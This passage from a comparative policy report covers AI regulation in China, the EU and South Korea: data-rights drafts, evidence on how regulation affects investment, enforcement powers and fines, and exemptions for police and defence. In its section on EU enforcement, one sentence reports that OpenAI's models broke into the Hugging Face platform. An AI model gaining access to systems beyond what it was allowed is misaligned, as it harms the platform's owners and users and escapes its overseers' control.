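The National Development and Reform Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) describes the first results. The government issued detailed AI Plus guidelines for ten sectors and drafted a plan for national bases where companies can test AI applications before full deployment. It also launched a National Venture Capital Guide Fund, with three regional funds and several smaller ones that invest in AI and other new technologies. By the end of 2025, large AI models had more than 600 million users in China. The agency is describing its own work, however, and many of these users would presumably have started using chatbots without AI Plus.

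China's government plans where computing capacity goes and tries to connect it. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project moves some processing from the crowded east to western regions with more land and energy. China had about 13.7 million standard server racks operating at the end of 2025. In July 2026 the agency's spokesperson cited an estimate that building computing networks would bring 4 trillion yuan (nearly $600 billion) of new direct investment during the five-year plan that runs to 2030, Securities Times reported. Most of this is supposed to come from companies, so the figure is a forecast of business investment rather than a state budget.

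### The November 2026 draft on data

Training data has become a larger part of this policy. On 8 June 2026 China released the final version of a plan to build more industrial data sets, particularly for robots and other AI that interacts with the physical world. CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) is a translation of the draft. Two days later, MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) reported on a broader plan in which the National Data Administration promised to put rules on data rights into practice.

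The same agency published draft opinions on data for AI on 26 November and allowed ten days for comments. Jiemian News' *国家数据局：推动数据产权制度在人工智能用数领域运用* (2026) carries the full text. The draft's 12 measures depend on three separate rights: to hold data, use it and trade in it. A company with the right to use data could train AI on it, and one with the right to trade in it could supply it to others for training. Both would have to respect the law, their contracts and other people's rights.

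Suppose a factory in Suzhou buys machines that send sensor readings to their manufacturer. The factory could obtain a copy of the readings and train a model on them or sell them to an AI developer. The manufacturer could do the same only with the factory's clear authorisation. (The EU gives users of connected products a similar right of access through a separate law, the Data Act.)

Several provisions would make life easier for developers:

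- If a contract for data doesn't specify what the buyer may do with it, the buyer may generally use it for training.
- Somebody who substantially transforms data that they have a right to use, for example by analysing it or extracting key information, may use or supply the result.
- A certificate from a data registry would be evidence that the buyer had taken reasonable care, and might reduce its liability.
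- A developer that discovers a legal problem with its data after training could keep its rights in the model, if it accepts the liability and the law allows.

The last of these addresses the problem that a developer can't simply remove one supplier's data from a finished model. But it could weaken the incentive to check data beforehand, because a careless developer benefits if the compensation is small and the model is valuable. It applies only where the law allows, which leaves room for stricter treatment, but the draft doesn't specify when a developer would lose the model.

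The agency also wants AI companies to give money, other data or access to their models in exchange for good data. It suggests offering creators free AI tools in return, though this may not satisfy illustrators whose customers have started using the same tools.

### What a statute would add

China can finance computing centres and tell ministries to use AI without an AI law. A law that only declared state support for research, data and infrastructure would repeat Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law and add little to the AI Plus initiative. Korea's experience suggests that even when a law requires the government to promote AI, the government still makes the important decisions in its budget.

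Policy documents are much weaker at settling claims between private parties. The data draft is guidance, so it cannot create a copyright exception or require a court to accept a registry certificate. It repeats that AI companies must respect copyright but leaves open whether training on protected works needs permission, which a statute could settle.

A law could also help companies by making existing rules easier to follow, as the EU's sandboxes and simplified documents are meant to do. According to Geopolitechs, AI Plus calls for progress on AI legislation and better procedures for filing and security assessment. Merging those procedures might help a small chatbot company more than a subsidy it is unlikely to win.

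A statute takes longer to correct than a policy document, so it makes sense to put targets and spending in policy documents and use statutes for rights and liability, where companies need rules that courts will apply.

### Does regulation reduce investment or delay products?

The strongest evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied the British financial regulator's sandbox, which opened in 2016, and found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering than similar companies that had not entered. Because companies joined in groups at different times, the researchers could compare early entrants with later ones. This comparison reduces the bias from regulators choosing promising companies, but doesn't remove it. Investors may also have moved money from other firms to those in the sandbox, in which case total investment would have risen by less.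 A financial start-up often can't trade without a licence, so it may gain more from a regulator's attention than an AI company would.

Researchers have learned most about the costs of regulation from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and found that the number of new apps fell by half after it took effect. The size and timing of the drop suggest that the law was responsible, but it affected apps across the whole store at once, leaving no comparable unaffected group. The study also covers a privacy law rather than an AI law, so it can show only that EU digital rules may have large effects on small developers.

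There is much less direct evidence on the AI Act. In 2022 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes AI, surveyed 113 European AI start-ups and found that 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. The survey recorded intentions, and it concerned a draft that lawmakers later changed. The duties for high-risk systems that worried many of the start-ups still don't apply, so it is too early to measure the duties' effect.

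Some AI products have reached Europe late. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July in the EU, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Apple held back AI features for European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed EU competition rules. Both cases support the complaint that EU rules delay launches, but neither delay can be blamed on the AI Act, which had not been adopted when Google waited and which Apple did not cite.

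Chinese rules have also delayed and removed products, even though the government promotes AI enthusiastically. Baidu introduced Ernie Bot in March 2023, more than five months before its approved public launch, although it probably spent part of that time improving the product. The withdrawal of Doubao's and Qwen's popular custom characters under the companion rules is a clearer example.

For South Korea, there is little to measure while the ministry is holding back from fines.

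National investment totals are a poor substitute for such studies. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Britain has no comprehensive AI law, so lacking one is not enough to attract investment on the American scale. Market size, the supply of venture capital and the presence of large technology companies all affect these totals, and private figures leave out much Chinese state investment.

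Better evidence on the EU may come after December 2027, when the Act's high-risk duties will apply to software that ranks job applicants but not to software that only schedules their interviews. If launches of ranking software fall in the EU while launches of scheduling software don't, and no similar gap appears in the United States, the Act will be a likely cause. Researchers would need to start counting launches before the deadline, because companies may rush to sell their systems in time to qualify for the exemption.

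## Supervisors, penalties and exemptions for the state

The EU can impose the largest fines of the three, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have fined anyone under the AI Act. China's AI rules carry much smaller fines, yet its regulators have already punished companies and taken products offline. South Korea's science ministry has put off most penalties until at least January 2027. All three systems are easier on governments than on companies. Only the EU's AI law requires police to get outside approval for live facial recognition.

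### Who enforces the rules

The EU divides enforcement between the Commission and national authorities. Under Article 3 (in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy), "AI Office" legally means the Commission when it does this work. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Since the Digital Omnibus it also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It would therefore supervise the maker of a companion app if the maker had trained its own model, but a national authority would normally do so if the maker rented a model from another company.

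Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. The EU treaties also forbid commissioners from taking instructions from governments. But the Commission proposes AI laws, promotes AI investment and negotiates with foreign governments on trade, so it has other interests to weigh when it investigates a large American company.

EU member states had until August 2025 to set up national supervision. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that Yicai cites. Some of the others may have appointed an authority without telling the Commission, and there seems to be no newer count. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor, which left Danes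 without a domestic route for complaints.

The Commission is also short of staff. Its unit for evaluating models, part of the larger AI Office, had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a short Czech news item, predicts that such a small team will act mostly on complaints. That seems likely, and it would favour companies whose faults are hard for outsiders to see.

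In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT both promotes the AI industry and enforces the AI Basic Act. The President appoints and can dismiss the minister. The President also chairs the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which steers policy across ministries but does not inspect or fine companies. Korea's privacy regulator is more independent because its commissioners serve fixed terms.

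China's lead regulator, the CAC, does not claim to be independent of politics. The same organisation is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace headed by Xi Jinping, and the Party counts it among its own central bodies. The CAC shares the work with the police, who pursue crimes and rumours, and with the industry ministry and the market regulator, which have their own powers over companies.

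### Inspections, orders and appeals

If the AI Office suspects that a companion app is manipulating lonely users into ruinous spending, it can start by requesting information. The company may refuse a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. It must comply if the Office issues a formal decision requiring the information. Officials can also inspect the company's premises. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

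The AI Office has to send the company its preliminary findings and let it see most of the file before finding a breach. The company can offer commitments, which the office may make binding in return for closing the case. If that fails, the office can order changes or take the app off the market. The company can go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

National authorities have similar powers over other companies. Once an authority finds that a system breaks the Act, the company gets no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can ban the system in its own country. Other member states must do the same unless one of them, or the Commission, objects within three months. For high-risk systems, inspectors may see the training data, but they can demand the source code only if they need it and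 other checks have failed.

Users have a weaker position than companies in these procedures. Anyone may complain under Article 85, but the authority only has to take the complaint "into account" in its work. The AI Act gives no right to compensation, so people would have to sue under other laws.

Korea's ministry can demand documents and send officials to a company when it suspects a breach or receives a complaint (Article 40). It can then order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. For most duties, including those for high-impact AI, it can fine a company only for disobeying such an order. A firm that sold a high-impact system without any risk management would not be fined if it promptly obeyed the ministry's order. The ministry can fine a company without first issuing an order if the company fails to tell users that they are dealing with AI or to appoint a required representative.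 If a company objects to a fine within 60 days, the fine has no effect until a court decides.

Chinese inspectors can ask a generative AI provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Under the Personal Information Protection Law they can also copy records, search premises and, with approval from the head of their agency, seize equipment. Regulators often begin by summoning managers for a talk. They can order app stores to remove an app, and the CAC can have foreign AI services blocked.

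Chinese law allows a company to ask for a hearing before a large fine, request administrative reconsideration within 60 days and sue the agency in court. In practice, large technology companies hardly ever sue the CAC. In 2022 the ride-hailing company Didi said it "sincerely" accepted a fine of 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). By then, its main app had been missing from Chinese app stores for a year. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley has pointed out that the CAC's Party status makes it uncertain how far laws on open government and judicial review bind it. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot also has a reason to avoid suing it.

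### A fine for a company with €2 billion in turnover

The EU's maximum fine is usually a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, a banned practice could therefore cost

7% × €2,000 million = €140 million,

because this exceeds the fixed sum of €35 million. A breach of the high-risk duties could cost

3% × €2,000 million = €60 million,

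which exceeds €15 million.

| Law | Maximum in the law | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (mostly from December 2027), transparency, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| EU AI Act, misleading information to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About €17,000 |
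| China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan | About €1.3 million |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% | €100 million, if worldwide turnover counts |

For small and medium-sized firms, the EU uses the lower of the two amounts instead. A start-up with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €70,000 for a banned practice, rather than €35 million.

The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to obey. The example company takes in about €5.5 million a day, so it could owe about €274,000 for each day it refuses. Without such payments, a rich company might prefer a single fine to opening its records.

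The maximum Korean fine equals about five minutes of this company's turnover. The company could lose more under other Korean laws. The privacy regulator can fine companies a share of their turnover, and in August 2025 it fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won (about $97 million) after a data leak. Lawyers also expect large damages suits after AI accidents, according to 이 (2026), in *AI 사고, 집단소송으로 번질 수도…CEO가 직접 챙겨야*. They advise chief executives to take charge of AI risks and to keep evidence that the company met its duties. That evidence may be more useful in a civil trial than in dealings with the ministry.

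The two Chinese maximums in the table come from older statutes. Under an amendment that took effect in January 2026, the 10 million yuan maximum applies only when the consequences are especially serious. The privacy law does not specify whether the 5% refers to worldwide or Chinese turnover. Officials have come close to that limit, fining Didi more than 4% of its revenue from the year before.

Fines under China's AI rules are small because the State Council generally caps fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is less than Korea's maximum. Chinese regulators can fine a chatbot company heavily only if it also breaches a statute, for example by misusing personal data. A comprehensive AI law could remove this limit, and the Model Law and the 2024 scholars' draft both propose maximum fines close to those in the privacy law.

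Maximum fines are a poor guide to what companies will pay. A regulator that can fine a company up to €60 million may accept a promise instead. A regulator can also end a business by removing its app, even if the most it can fine the company is 100,000 yuan.

### What regulators have done so far

China has by far the longest enforcement record. In April 2026, the CAC punished three online services for failing to label AI content properly. The services received orders and warnings, and officials also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) identifies the services as the video editor Jianying, the chatbot app Cat Box and the image generator Jimeng. All three belong to ByteDance, so large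 companies can be penalised too.

The CAC published another set of cases on 15 September. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, picks out several that matter for AI:

- A company in Sichuan ran a small program inside WeChat for chatting and making pictures. It had not labelled its output or completed a security assessment, and regulators took the program offline.
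- A company in Jiangsu resold access to other firms' models through two websites, also without an assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct this.
- A property company in Chongqing used more than ten cameras to store over 5,000 facial records for marketing, without customers' separate consent. It received a warning and a fine.

The Jiangsu case is the most useful for other companies because it shows that a reseller can't leave compliance entirely to the model's developer. But the CAC chooses which cases to publish, so the published cases don't show how often it catches offenders or how consistently it treats them.

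The CAC's large campaign against AI misuse is harder to interpret. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that officials had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC had already announced more than 6 million removals in July, according to the law firm newsletter *人工智能月刊* (Merits & Tree, 2026), so the later figures presumably cover a separate phase. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* lists Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies involved in the first phase, though not all of them necessarily broke a rule. The campaign mostly targeted fake news, impersonation, and sexual or violent content. These totals measure how much material officials removed, and people may have replaced much of it soon afterwards.

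Police also punish individual users. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes several such cases among 14 that the police ministry publicised in August. One man had used AI to make a fake video of a car crash. Another had wrongly claimed that a carmaker's genuine video was AI-generated. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. Companies need protection from invented accidents, but a critic who makes an honest mistake about a car's safety could have reason to worry.

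EU enforcement of the AI Act has so far consisted of requests for information and the investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has opened channels for public complaints, for companies that build on others' models and for whistleblowers, Yicai reports. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. By October the Commission faced wider criticism over the pace and staffing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

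Privacy regulators have moved faster than AI regulators in both Europe and Korea. Italy's privacy authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. The next month, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. Downloads resumed in April. Both authorities already enforced privacy law with experienced staff and established procedures, which the new AI supervisors will take years to acquire.

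### Defence, security and the police

Laws that supervise companies strictly can still exempt the state. The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies the system. Korea's similar exemption leaves the government to specify by decree which systems qualify. China's generative AI measures cover only services for the public, so they don't apply to a model that the army or a ministry uses only internally.

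These exemptions exist because a public register of military AI would help an enemy and because EU countries keep national security outside EU powers. But "national security" can be interpreted broadly, and a government that wants to avoid the AI Act could give a task to its intelligence service instead of its police.

The EU's limits on live facial recognition are the strictest rule that any of the three AI laws places on police. Suppose police in Lille want to scan faces at a railway station to find a kidnapped child. This is one of the permitted purposes, along with stopping an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Several conditions apply:

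1. France must first have passed a law that allows such searches.
2. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. In an emergency they may register it later.
3. A judge or an independent authority must approve the search. In an emergency the police may start at once but must ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete everything.
4. They may look only for the child they named, and must report the search to the AI and data protection authorities.

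No one may suffer a legal penalty solely because the system produced a match. This protects a passer-by who merely resembles the kidnapper, although the police could still stop and question them.

The ban covers only live recognition. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, the system will be high-risk, and from December 2027 they will generally need approval within 48 hours. It can be hard to decide what counts as live. Hungary passed a law in 2025 that let police use facial recognition for minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march. Civil rights groups argued that the searches could be fast enough to count as live, in which case minor offences would be far outside the ban's exceptions.

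Supervision of police AI is also less public than supervision of companies. Data protection authorities, or bodies with the same independence, will supervise most high-risk police systems. But the technical documents of systems that the police develop themselves stay on police premises, where only officials with security clearance may see them, and the police register their systems in a closed part of the EU database. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Regulators have imposed such fines under privacy law. In 2021, the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way, partly in software that scored the risk of childcare benefit fraud.

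Korea's high-impact list includes biometric analysis in criminal investigations and arrests, but the Act doesn't ban live facial recognition or require a judge's approval for it. If the police buy a system, they would probably count as a user under the ministry's guidelines, like the bank with its loan software, and the seller would keep the main duties. The National Human Rights Commission recommended in 2023 that public bodies stop using live facial recognition in public places until a law regulates it.

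An earlier case shows how mild the consequences can be. Korea's Justice Ministry gave companies about 170 million facial images of travellers to train AI for border control. In 2022 the privacy regulator accepted the training as lawful and fined the ministry 1 million won (about $800) for not disclosing that outside companies were handling the data.

China's privacy law applies to state bodies as well as companies. It requires state bodies to stay within their legal powers and, normally, to inform people whose data they handle. If a state body breaks these rules, a higher authority orders a correction and disciplines the staff, but the law sets no fine for the body itself. Article 26 of the law allows cameras and facial recognition in public places where public security requires them, with clear signs. The Chongqing property company needed customers' separate consent because it used their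 faces for marketing. Police using the same cameras at the same door would not need that consent, and no Chinese AI rule requires them to ask a judge. China's oversight of companies is therefore almost separate from its limits on government, and a new AI law could tighten that oversight without changing those limits.

### The case for Party-led coordination, and against it

The Party influences AI law well before the CAC enforces anything. According to Merits & Tree's newsletter, its Politburo called for a better system of AI governance in July 2026. The NDRC promised to speed up work on the AI law on 31 July.

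The Standing Committee's 2026 plan officially justifies this by calling the Party's leadership the "soul" of the socialist rule of law and the fundamental guarantee of good legislation. Under the plan, Party committees lead, people's congresses guide the work, the government supports it and others take part. Laws are meant to ensure that the Party's decisions are carried out in full.

There is also a practical argument that doesn't depend on that ideology. Ministries tend to defend their own jurisdiction, and a body above them can settle disputes and make them act together. Seven agencies jointly produced the generative AI measures quickly, which supports this argument.

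Critics object that nobody outside the Party can challenge the coordinator. Courts can review an agency's fine, but not the Politburo's decision to favour growth one year and control the next. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese technology regulation, argues in *High Wire* (2024) that this kind of hierarchy produces sharp swings in enforcement. Officials leave a booming industry alone until the leadership signals concern, then compete to be strict. Between 2020 and 2022, for example, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant and moved against Didi and many other companies.

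Public debate also suffers. The 2026 plan calls for better ways to assess public opinion before officials submit a bill or publish it for comment. Drafters could use these assessments to notice objections early, but also to avoid publishing anything that would attract objections.

Ministries do need coordination, but that doesn't justify making the coordinator immune from challenge. Korea's presidential council also coordinates ministries, and courts can still overrule the ministry that enforces the Act. Party leadership also hasn't produced an AI law quickly.
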